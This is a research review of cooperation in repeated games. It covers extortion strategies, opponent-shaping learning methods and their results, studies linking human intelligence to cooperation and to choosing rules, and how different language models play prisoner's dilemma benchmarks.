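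As χ grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 2.5 and the other player's approaches 1, so the learner has less and less reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson tested adapting players numerically with Axelrod's payoffs and χ = 5. In each of ten variants, a player that took small steps towards a higher score ended up giving the extortioner its maximum score of 3.94, while scoring 1.59 itself. They did not prove that this happens in every case.

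A longer memory does not help a player facing an extortioner. Press and Dyson prove that, against an opponent with a memory of one round, any strategy with a longer memory produces the same scores as some strategy that also remembers only one round. Modelling the opponent can help. A player who believes that the extortioner might change strategy can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope of getting better terms. Refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner's strategy is in fact fixed. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing.

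Experiments with people fit this reasoning fairly well. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs that used either extortionate or generous zero-determinant strategies. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. People probably see less point in punishing an opponent they know is a program.

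However, extortion does badly against itself. If both players impose a factor of 2, each player's gain must be twice the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Two fixed extortioners therefore earn the same as two defectors. This weakness matters in a population where successful strategies spread and meet copies of themselves. *The Art of War* reports Adami and Hintze's finding that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolution, but can be effective if players can recognise their opponents and treat each type differently.

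### Adding the other player's next step to the gradient

A learning agent can discover this kind of leverage for itself if it takes the other player's learning into account. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two players' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards. A naive gradient learner updates its policy by

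θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁,

where ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁ and α is the size of the step. This step takes the other player's policy as fixed.

LOLA assumes that the other player is about to take a naive step of its own, β∇₂V₂, and maximises the reward that player 1 would get after that step. To a first approximation, the update becomes

**θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁ + αβ(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.**

The added term is the product of two effects. ∇₂V₁ measures how much player 1 would gain or lose from changes in the other player's policy. ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how player 1's policy changes the direction in which the other player learns. The term therefore moves player 1 towards policies that teach the other player to behave in ways that benefit player 1.

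A simplified case shows how this leads to reciprocity. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability x regardless of history, while player 1 cooperates with probability p after the other player cooperates and q after they defect. All three probabilities start at 1/2. With the running payoffs, the ordinary gradient is −1/2 for both p and q, because cooperating lowers player 1's payoff and the other player doesn't respond to it. A naive learner therefore lowers both. But raising p increases the other player's reward for cooperating, and raising q reduces it. LOLA's extra term accounts for this effect, which changes the gradients to −1/2 + 4β for p and −1/2 − 4β for q. If β is above 1/8, p rises and q falls, which moves player 1 towards tit-for-tat.

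Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma 50 times, with a discount factor of 0.96. The scores here are theirs plus 3, to match the payoffs used in this report. When the learners could calculate their gradients exactly, LOLA pairs played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged 1.94 a round, while naive pairs averaged 1.02. Foerster and colleagues also report a tit-for-tat rate of 20.8% for the naive pairs, but this probably reflects states in which tit-for-tat and constant defection make the same move. If a fifth of these pairs had cooperated throughout, their average would have been about 1.2. When the learners had to estimate gradients from sampled games, the LOLA pairs' tit-for-tat rate fell to 66.4% and their average to 1.83.

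LOLA averaged 1.72 against a naive learner, which averaged 1.46. In a separate set of runs, two naive learners averaged 1.01 each and two LOLA learners averaged 1.96 each. A player therefore does better with LOLA whichever of the two rules the other player uses, and both do best when both use it, so the choice between the rules is not itself a prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version that anticipates a LOLA update instead of a naive one. It earned 1.83 against LOLA, less than LOLA earned against itself.

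### What happens when only one side can look far ahead

That last result suggested that LOLA would be hard to exploit, but it covered only players that make small gradient steps. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that plans over many of the other player's updates and needs no information about how that player learns.

M-FOS treats the learning process as a larger game in which each move is a complete strategy. The players play the prisoner's dilemma with their current strategies and collect their rewards. The other player then updates its strategy by its own rule, while M-FOS chooses a new strategy, and they play again. Over thousands of runs, each 100 updates long, M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequence of strategies earns the most. It learns from the results, so it never differentiates the other player's learning rule. In the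 simple matrix games, however, Lu and colleagues let it observe the other player's full current strategy.

Each entry in the table is the row learner's average score against the column learner, on the scale of the running payoffs.

| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 1.02 | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| **LOLA** | 1.70 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| **M-FOS** | 2.49 | 2.27 | 1.99 |

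A naive learner benefits from playing LOLA, but does worse against M-FOS than against another naive learner. It scores only 0.86 against M-FOS, less than the 1 it could guarantee by always defecting. A fixed extortioner could not push a player who responds optimally this low, but M-FOS can do it to a naive learner because the learner takes time to adjust. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner is fairly cooperative, then switches back and forth between extortion and outright defection, so the learner is always responding to a strategy that has already changed. Against a player that could see M-FOS's next strategy and calculate a near-perfect reply, M-FOS settled on something close to a zero-determinant extortion strategy and averaged 2.29.

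The figures for M-FOS against LOLA need some caution because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisers and reported the better result. The version trained with a genetic algorithm exploited LOLA, while the version trained with a standard policy-gradient method reached almost equal cooperation with it, at 1.97 and 1.98. So a player can clearly exploit LOLA, but it is much less clear that a capable learner will always find out how.

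Two M-FOS agents cooperated with each other, largely through tit-for-tat. But they had already learned to shape naive learners before they began to face each other. Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents, because they considered starting with two untrained agents unstable and too dependent on the starting point.

### Wrong assumptions and richer games

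When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. This mistake does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can be disastrous in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In Lu and colleagues' version, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 100.

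In the game of chicken, LOLA learns to go straight with high probability, because a naive learner will respond by swerving. LOLA scored 0.94 a round against a naive learner. When two LOLA agents played each other, each waited for the other to swerve, and they averaged −85.96. Moving first also matters here. When M-FOS started from a random strategy, as it normally does, LOLA beat it 0.87 to −0.94. When M-FOS could choose its starting strategy, it won 0.5 to −1.5.

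Both methods also had some success in the Coin Game, in which two agents pick up red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners collect both colours indiscriminately. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60%, only modestly better than indiscriminate collecting, when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour. Many of a neural network's parameters cannot be recovered from actions alone, so the inferred policy was only a rough guide to how the other agent would learn.

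In the Coin Game, where M-FOS had to work from past play, Lu and colleagues found the same difference between one-sided and mutual shaping. Two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each, and two naive learners scored 4.25 each. When M-FOS played a naive learner, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the naive learner −24.62, so their combined score was less than half that of the M-FOS pair. One-sided shaping thus increased the combined score compared with no shaping, but the shaper's score rose by more than the combined score did, leaving the naive learner worse off.

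### Giving credit for later learning

Learning to shape a naive learner is difficult partly because the learner usually plays many games in parallel before it updates its policy, so one move in one game hardly affects the update. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) derives a policy gradient that accounts for this correctly.

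Suppose a naive learner plays 100 games at a time. If the shaper punishes a defection in one of them, it loses 1 point now, but the learner becomes slightly more cooperative in all 100 games after its next update. If that earns the shaper 0.02 points per game, it gains 2 points for the 1 it lost. A method that credits the punishment only with later rewards in the same game would count a gain of 0.02 against a loss of 1, and the shaper would stop punishing. Meulemans and colleagues' method credits each action with later rewards in its own game up to the next update, and with rewards in all the games after that update. They show that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game and so tends to lose the benefit of shaping.

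Meulemans and colleagues give their agents a single policy that takes in many episodes of past play, so the agents can see how the other player changes over time. The agents do not need to know the other player's policy or learning rule, and they avoid LOLA's second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from samples. Meulemans and colleagues report cooperation and high rewards in standard social dilemmas and in a harder game that requires agents to coordinate long sequences of actions, adapted from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments.

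They also used the iterated prisoner's dilemma to explain why learning awareness leads to cooperation. The best policy against a naive learner is extortion, so an agent that meets naive learners has a reason to abandon constant defection. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each shapes the other into cooperating more. In this account, mutual cooperation emerges because agents meet both naive learners and other learning-aware agents.

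This doesn't contradict the earlier result that two extortioners earn no more than two defectors, because those extortioners had fixed strategies. In the example with χ = 2, either player could raise their own score by cooperating more, because the other returned cooperation 80% of the time. Two extortioners that are still learning both make that change.

### Cooperation from a varied pool of opponents

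The methods so far either build in an assumption about how the other player learns or divide the agents into fast naive learners and slow shapers. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can learn to cooperate without either if they train against sufficiently varied opponents.

Their agents are small sequence models, networks with 128 hidden units that process the whole history of a game in order. Each game lasts 100 rounds. An agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy that remembers only the previous round. The fixed strategy has five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody tells the agent which kind of opponent it has, so it must work this out from the moves.

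Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. The other, predictive policy improvement, first trains a sequence model to predict actions, observations and rewards. The agent then uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds, gives more weight to actions with better simulated results, and retrains the model on the games it plays. With both methods, agents in the mixed pool came to cooperate with each other, in results averaged over 10 random seeds.

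To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in separate steps, using predictive policy improvement:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and to switch to the best reply. Its weights did not change during play, so this was in-context learning, meaning adaptation through the history that the network takes in.
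2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion. Because the frozen agent adapted to whatever it faced, the new one could lead it to cooperate on unequal terms, just as Press and Dyson's extortioner does with a learner.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and the updates to their weights then reinforced this from one game to the next.

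In the mixed pool, the random strategies keep adaptation useful, and adaptation leaves the agents open to extortion by each other. Each agent is therefore a naive learner within a game and a shaper over training. Early in training, agents tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and then cooperated more. But they mostly defected when they recognised a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate as tit-for-tat does.

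Two further experiments support this explanation. The learning agents ended up in mutual defection when they trained without the random strategies. They also did so when they were given information about their opponent at the start, either a fixed strategy's exact probabilities or a signal that they were facing another learner. The extra information left both players worse off because an agent that already knows its opponent has no need to adapt during the game, so the other agent has no adaptation to shape.

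The explanation is less secure for A2C. When Weis and colleagues repeated the separate steps with this algorithm, the agents learned to extort, but with some random seeds, two extortioners that had begun to cooperate fell back into defection. The game also had a fixed length of 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues regard as long enough for networks this small to behave as if it had no end. A more capable agent might learn to defect in the last round and then, by backward induction, in earlier ones. Their result therefore shows that standard learning methods can produce cooperation, but not that cooperation would last if the agents became more capable.

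### Language models that shape other language models

The first experiments on shaping with language models had less encouraging results for the prisoner's dilemma. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on repeated two-player games. Both copies were naive learners in the baseline, while one was a shaper in the main experiments.

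The naive copy saw only the previous round's moves and updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count, in words, of how often each outcome had occurred. It updated only after five episodes, so its reward reflected how its play had influenced the other copy's learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues confirmed that the extra information alone did not produce the effect.

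When each model maximised its own payoff, the shaper exploited the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive copies defected and scored 1 each. When a shaper played a naive copy, the shaper scored 3.96 and the naive copy 0.10. (The payoffs differ from those in the report's running example, but mutual defection still gives each player 1.) The shaper cooperated often at first, then much less. It held steady while the other copy kept cooperating, then slowly stopped cooperating almost entirely. It did just as well against copies that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In Chicken, the shaper scored 2.98 and the other copy 1.01, whereas naive pairs had averaged 2 each.

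These margins partly reflect how poorly the naive copies learned. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure at least 1 by defecting. The naive copy also learned poorly in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. It lost almost every round, averaging −0.99, when choosing at random would have let it break even on average. A better learner would probably limit these losses, although M-FOS's success against near-perfect replies suggests that it might still have to accept a lower payoff than M-FOS.

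Shaping benefited both models in two other games. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can hunt a hare alone for a smaller, certain reward. Naive pairs settled on hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper, both models hunted stags and averaged 3.96. Here the shaper had no reason to exploit the other model, because it also did best when both cooperated.

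In the other game, a modified prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation until it was the shaper's best outcome, so only the naive copy still faced a prisoner's dilemma. The shaper and the naive copy earned 5.88 and 2.86 by cooperating, while naive pairs still defected and earned 1 each. This shows that a model that already prefers mutual cooperation can teach a selfish partner to cooperate. It doesn't show that a selfish shaper would do so, and the result in the unmodified game suggests that it would not.

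Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' rewards does not work either. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered this, but it moved the equilibrium to an outcome in which the shaper cooperates and the other player defects. All of their experiments had only one shaper and used a small model that could reply only with a single token for its move. It is still unknown whether two language models that can both shape would restrain each other, as M-FOS agents do.

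## Do more intelligent people cooperate more, and do people choose rules that favour cooperation?

Students who score higher on a reasoning test cooperate more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas if the game is likely to continue. They start out no more cooperative than other students, but they carry out cooperative strategies more consistently. When people can choose the rules, many reject rules that would help them cooperate, and change their minds only after seeing the rules work. There is very little evidence on whether more intelligent people choose better rules.

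### Grouping students by test score

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran the most direct test. Students at the University of Warwick first took a version of Raven's matrices, a standard reasoning test in which each puzzle is a grid of patterns with one missing. They had 30 seconds for each of 30 puzzles. Two days later, those who had scored above the median came back for one session and the rest for another, and they played only against others in their own session. They were not told the reason for the split, and of about 100 participants who later answered a question about it, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

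The payoffs were T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12. After each round, the game continued with probability δ, and when it ended, everyone started a new game with a new partner. δ was 0.75 for 130 of the students and 0.5 for another 110. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.08, and grim trigger is risk dominant above about 0.39. Both values of δ are above these thresholds.

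When δ was 0.75, the two groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% among the higher scorers and stayed at about 40% among the lower scorers. When δ was 0.5, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of higher scorers, where it rose. So the higher scorers were not simply more inclined to cooperate. In a questionnaire, they were also no more likely than the lower scorers to say they cooperated because it was right or felt nice.

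Proto and colleagues then estimated which strategies people used in their last five games with δ at 0.75, and what each strategy would earn per round against the mix of strategies in the same group. Conditional strategies here include tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov.

| | Share of higher scorers | Payoff among higher scorers | Share of lower scorers | Payoff among lower scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
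| **Always defect** | 4% | 32.65 | 44% | 28.97 |
| **Always cooperate** | 9% | 46.49 | 3% | 32.03 |
| **Conditional** | 87% | 46.90 | 53% | 36.36 |

Nearly half of the lower scorers always defected, although a conditional strategy would have earned them about 7 units more per round. Their defection also reduced what the conditional players in their group could earn. The gap between the groups therefore reflects both people's own choices and the choices of others in their group. The higher scorers decided faster and so played more games, but this does not explain the whole gap, because after the same amount of play, 21% of the higher scorers and 43% of the lower scorers always defected.

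There were only four sessions of each kind at each value of δ, and people in the same session influence each other, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if the same number of students had acted independently. However, the pattern at δ = 0.75 was similar across sessions.

Personality mattered less in the long run. Proto and colleagues grouped other students by agreeableness and by conscientiousness. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the end. The more conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because conscientious people tend to be cautious, and anyone who cooperates risks being the only one who does.

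### Small lapses with large costs

Proto and colleagues think that the lower scorers often understood the cooperative strategy but failed to stick to it. Psychologists call this goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but doesn't follow it when it applies.

Defecting after a round of mutual cooperation earns 50 units instead of 48, but if the partner uses grim trigger, the defector then loses 23 units in every later round. With δ at 0.75, a game lasts three more rounds on average, so the defector gives up an average of 69 units to gain 2. Players defected in only about 2.5% of the rounds that followed mutual cooperation, but lower scorers did so more often. Each defection can end cooperation with that partner and make the partner warier of their next partner, so a small difference in how often players defect can grow into a large difference in cooperation. Higher scorers were also,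 if anything, more reliable in punishing defection, which gave their partners a stronger reason to cooperate.

If this explanation is right, intelligence should matter only in games that offer a gain now at the cost of a loss later. Proto and colleagues compared the prisoner's dilemma with three other games, all with δ at 0.75:

- In the Stag Hunt, a player who abandons the joint hunt loses immediately, so there is no temptation to resist. Both groups soon hunted stags together and continued to do so.
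- In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to match, but each prefers a different match. One gets 48 and the other 25 if they match, and both get 0 if they don't. They can share the gains by taking turns. The two groups matched equally often, although the higher scorers took turns more often.
- In a variant with a compromise, both players can get 48, but either can grab 52 and leave the other with 12. Here the higher scorers reached the compromise more often.

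The explanation came from the prisoner's dilemma results, and Proto and colleagues then chose the other games to test it, so those games are better evidence for it than the prisoner's dilemma is. But the statistics are less clear than the overall pattern. In the Battle of the Sexes, once turn-taking was established, higher scorers also departed from it less often, though this result falls just short of the usual standard of significance. In the Stag Hunt, departures were so rare that the estimate cannot rule out an effect as large as the one in the prisoner's dilemma.

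Some of these "errors" may also have been deliberate. A player surrounded by defectors has good reason to expect cooperation to end, and may choose to defect first. But this can explain only part of the difference, since even among the lower scorers conditional cooperation earned more than constant defection. The higher scorers took longer to defect than to cooperate, while the lower scorers took about the same time over both. This fits the idea that cooperation had become a habit for the higher scorers.

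### Mixed groups and known scores

Proto and colleagues also mixed high and low scorers in the same sessions, using a further 110 students. Over the first dozen games, cooperation was about 14 percentage points lower in the low-scoring sessions than in the mixed ones, so each player earned about 3.5 units less per round. The high-scoring sessions did not differ significantly from the mixed ones. In the mixed sessions, the higher scorers cooperated more throughout, and by the end the two groups earned similar amounts. The higher scorers showed no sign of exploiting the lower scorers the way M-FOS exploits naive learners.

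Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found more cooperation and higher average payoffs in mixed groups than in separate ones. Lower scorers were better off in mixed groups, but higher scorers were worse off. The 2020 version of the paper adds that where errors are more common, people choose less lenient strategies, which let fewer defections pass before retaliating. This protects a player from exploitation, but it also means that more errors lead to retaliation.

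In these experiments, people did not know their partner's intelligence score. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told both players each other's scores in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. Higher scorers trusted their partner less when they knew the partner had scored lower. In a Battle of the Sexes where the two ways to coordinate paid fairly similar amounts, disclosure also disrupted coordination, because higher scorers tried to force the outcome they preferred.

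Cooperation may depend on what people learn about their particular partner. In two early sessions, Proto and colleagues told participants their own score and the session's average, and cooperation looked much the same as in the other sessions. Two sessions are too few to settle this, but able players' cooperation clearly depends on what they expect from the other player, and a partner's low score can be enough to lower that expectation.

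### Universities and truck drivers

Earlier evidence for a link between intelligence and cooperation came from comparing universities. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) collected repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the main American college admissions test. The result held under a variety of statistical checks.

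Jones's evidence is still indirect, because universities with high average scores differ from others in many ways that could affect cooperation, including how wealthy their students are and how likely the students are to meet again. An average also cannot show whether the highest-scoring students were the ones who cooperated. Proto and colleagues make a similar criticism, but note that Jones's result agrees with theirs.

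*Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009) measured individuals instead. 1,066 trainee truck drivers at an American company took a Raven's test and made choices in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Each player starts with $5. The first mover sends all of it or nothing, and the second mover then sends back any whole number of dollars up to 5. The experimenters double whatever either player sends. If both send everything, each ends up with $10, and if neither sends anything, each keeps $5. If one sends everything and the other sends nothing, the sender ends up with nothing and the other with $15. These payoffs are five times the 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the running example.

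A selfish second mover would send nothing back, so a first mover who expected this would send nothing either. But 67% of the trainees sent their $5 as first mover. Second movers who received it sent back an average of $3.73, which became $7.46, so first movers who sent their $5 earned more on average than if they had kept it.

Trainees with higher scores were better at predicting what first movers would do and more likely to send the money themselves. Those at the top of the scale were about 28 percentage points more likely to send it than those at the bottom. When Burks and colleagues controlled for attitudes to risk and for how much each trainee expected to get back, the difference fell to 21 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level. So some of the apparent cooperation was probably a good investment by people who judged the odds well.

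That reasoning cannot explain how the second movers behaved, because no later round follows and a selfish player gains nothing by sending money back. Yet trainees with higher scores sent back more after receiving $5 and less after receiving nothing. Burks and colleagues suggest that more able people may be better at learning norms of reciprocity in everyday life, where people meet again, and that they apply these norms in the experiment.

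The relationships are weak. The correlation between test score and the amount sent back was 0.09 after a transfer of $5 and −0.17 after no transfer, so score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the first case and about 3% in the second. Burks and colleagues controlled for schooling, income, personality and several other characteristics in their main comparisons, but they could not assign intelligence at random, so an unmeasured characteristic might still explain part of the pattern.

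However, other evidence from one-round games links higher intelligence to more defection. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* proposes that more intelligent people are more likely to understand the features of an experiment that make defection rational. This need not conflict with the truck drivers' behaviour. The higher-scoring trainees were more responsive to what the other player had done, not more generous in general. In the standard one-round game, both players choose at once, so neither can respond to the other's move.

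### Moving to a group with sanctions

In all of these experiments, the researchers set the rules. *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two sets of rules for a public goods game, a social dilemma with more than two players. Each player gets 20 tokens and can contribute any number of them to a common project. The experimenters multiply the total contributions by 1.6 and divide the result equally among the group. In a group of eight, each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.2 to the player who contributed it.

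The experiment had 84 participants, split into separate populations of 12. At the start of each of the 30 rounds, everyone chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions could see what the others had contributed and then pay to punish or reward them. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 1.

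Only about a third of the participants chose the group with sanctions in the first round. By the last round more than 90% were in it, and they were contributing nearly all of their tokens. Contributions in the group without sanctions had fallen almost to zero. Many people who had contributed little in that group contributed heavily as soon as they switched.

Standard theory predicts none of this for selfish players. Punishing costs tokens, so a selfish player would not punish in the last round and, by backward induction, would not punish or contribute in any earlier round. The group with sanctions succeeded because enough members were willing to pay to punish, and others could see how each group was doing and move to the more successful one. The experiment is strong evidence that people can find better rules by trial and comparison. The reluctance in the first round suggests that most of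 them did not foresee how well those rules would work.

### Voting to keep a prisoner's dilemma

People who must vote on a rule before seeing its effects cannot learn this way. In *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) had participants play a prisoner's dilemma and then vote on whether to replace it. The alternative was the same game with a tax of 1 on cooperating and 4 on defecting. The table shows a player's own payoffs in each game.

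| | Dilemma, other cooperates | Dilemma, other defects | With taxes, other cooperates | With taxes, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| **Defect** | 11 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

The taxes lower every payoff but make cooperating the dominant strategy. Selfish players would therefore earn 8 each with the taxes and 5 each without them. But a majority voted to keep the prisoner's dilemma.

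The vote makes sense for someone who expects others to behave as they did before, because if both players keep defecting, the taxes reduce each player's payoff from 5 to 1. Dal Bó and colleagues asked participants how they expected others to play in each game, and found that they systematically underestimated how much the taxes would change other people's behaviour. They also found that these mistaken beliefs helped cause the votes and were not just a rationalisation of them. The voters made much the same mistake as a naive learner. Participants also made the reverse mistake, voting for changes that raised every payoff directly but created a social dilemma and left them worse off.

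### Offering payments before play

Players can also change the incentives themselves, without a vote. In *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Andreoni and Varian (1999) let each player make a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. Both players saw the offers before they chose their moves. With the running example's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperation becomes the dominant strategy for both if each offers the other slightly more than 1. The two payments cancel out when both cooperate, so each still earns 2.

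Participants first played the dilemma without offers of payment and then with them. Cooperation roughly doubled, from about a quarter of choices to about half, but it remained well short of the full cooperation that theory predicts for selfish players. Andreoni and Varian found signs that people's taste for cooperation and fairness affected how they responded to the offers. An offer just large enough to sway a selfish player may not sway someone who thinks it unfair.

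### Do more intelligent people choose better rules?

The only direct evidence seems to be correlational. Putterman, Tyran and Kamei (2011), in *Public Goods and Voting on Formal Sanction Schemes*, let groups in a public goods game vote on the details of a system of fines, which could solve free riding or make it worse depending on those details. Most groups soon voted for fines that led to efficient outcomes. Intelligence was related to how people voted, but so were gender, political attitudes and willingness to cooperate.

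No experiment appears to have grouped people by test score, as Proto and colleagues did, and then let each group choose its own rules. There is some reason to expect that higher scorers would choose better. The voters in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment chose badly because they misjudged how others would behave, and the higher-scoring truck drivers were better at predicting what others would do. But the drivers were predicting behaviour under rules they had already been shown. Someone who is good at that may not be good at predicting how behaviour will change under rules that nobody has yet tried, which is what voters have to do.

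## Do more capable language models cooperate more?

More capable language models do not consistently cooperate more or less than weaker ones. Recent models defect in single-round dilemmas, as a selfish player should. In group games from early 2025, models trained to reason contributed less than ordinary ones. But in repeated two-player games, larger models usually return cooperation more reliably than smaller models from the same family. Some models contribute even when nobody gains from it, so frequent cooperation is not always a sign of good reasoning.

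### Single-round games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compares language models that answer directly, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, with reasoning models, such as o1, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4o cooperated at a high rate in economic games. Reasoning made models less likely to cooperate and less likely to punish players who broke a cooperative norm. The title comes from research on people, who gave more when they decided quickly than when they stopped to think.

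Both of those models are now out of date. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas with or without extended reasoning, so the difference seems to have disappeared. Defection is the dominant strategy in a single round, so we would expect this from models that have become better at comparing payoffs, and we can infer little from it about repeated games.

### Repeated two-player games

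Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds. The models saw the full history, knew which round was last, and chose between options labelled with neutral letters such as J and F. Sixteen models, most of them small, played each other and a set of fixed strategies, while nine larger models played only the fixed strategies.

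Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in other kinds of game, scoring from 0.62 to 0.85 in coordination games and from 0.28 to 0.38 on an index of competitiveness. Affonso concludes that models have converged on competitive play but not on cooperation.

The cooperation rates partly reflect the opponents, though. A tit-for-tat player cooperates less often when it meets more defectors. At least three of the 13 fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma open with a defection, and Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round but in only 71% of second rounds. How a model responds to the other player's previous move is more informative. The table gives these responses for six models, along with how often each cooperated in the last two rounds.

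| | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | In round 9 | In round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 62.8% | 0.4% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

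Most of the larger models play something close to tit-for-tat. Affonso likens Google's Gemini 3 models to grim trigger because they almost never cooperate after a defection, but this fits tit-for-tat equally well. The two strategies differ only once the other player goes back to cooperating, so we can't distinguish them from these figures. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B instead cooperated less often after the other player cooperated (14% of the time) than after a defection (22%), so an opponent would do well to defect against it.

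Gemini 3 Pro's play at the end is close to the best a selfish player can do against tit-for-tat. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating in round 9 and defecting in round 10 earns 3 + 5 = 8. Defecting in both rounds earns 5 + 1 = 6, and cooperating in both earns 3 + 3 = 6. Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro to the selfish player in Kreps and colleagues' model, who imitates tit-for-tat until near the end. Opus 4.6 treated the last round like any other. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but does not rule out that it just doesn't apply backward induction.

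The models always knew when the game would end, so these results cannot show whether they cooperate more when δ is higher. Affonso also did not vary how much of the history the models could see.

### Size, generation and developer

Within a family, larger models usually cooperate more often after the other player has cooperated. GPT-4.1 Nano did so 35% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 63%, and the full GPT-4.1 72%. GPT-5 Nano did so 2% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 11%, and the larger GPT-5.4 65%. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, did so 69% of the time, and the larger Claude models about 90%. Google's models are an exception, since the smaller Gemini 3 Flash returned cooperation slightly more often than Gemini 3 Pro. The general pattern resembles Proto and colleagues' finding that people with higher scores carried out conditional strategies more consistently.

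Overall cooperation rates exaggerate this effect of size. Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 72%, but Haiku's opponents had cooperated in half of the preceding rounds and Opus's in 72% of them. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus did and responded at its usual rates, the gap would have been about 17 percentage points instead of about 32. This correction is rough because a model's own play also influences its opponents' play.

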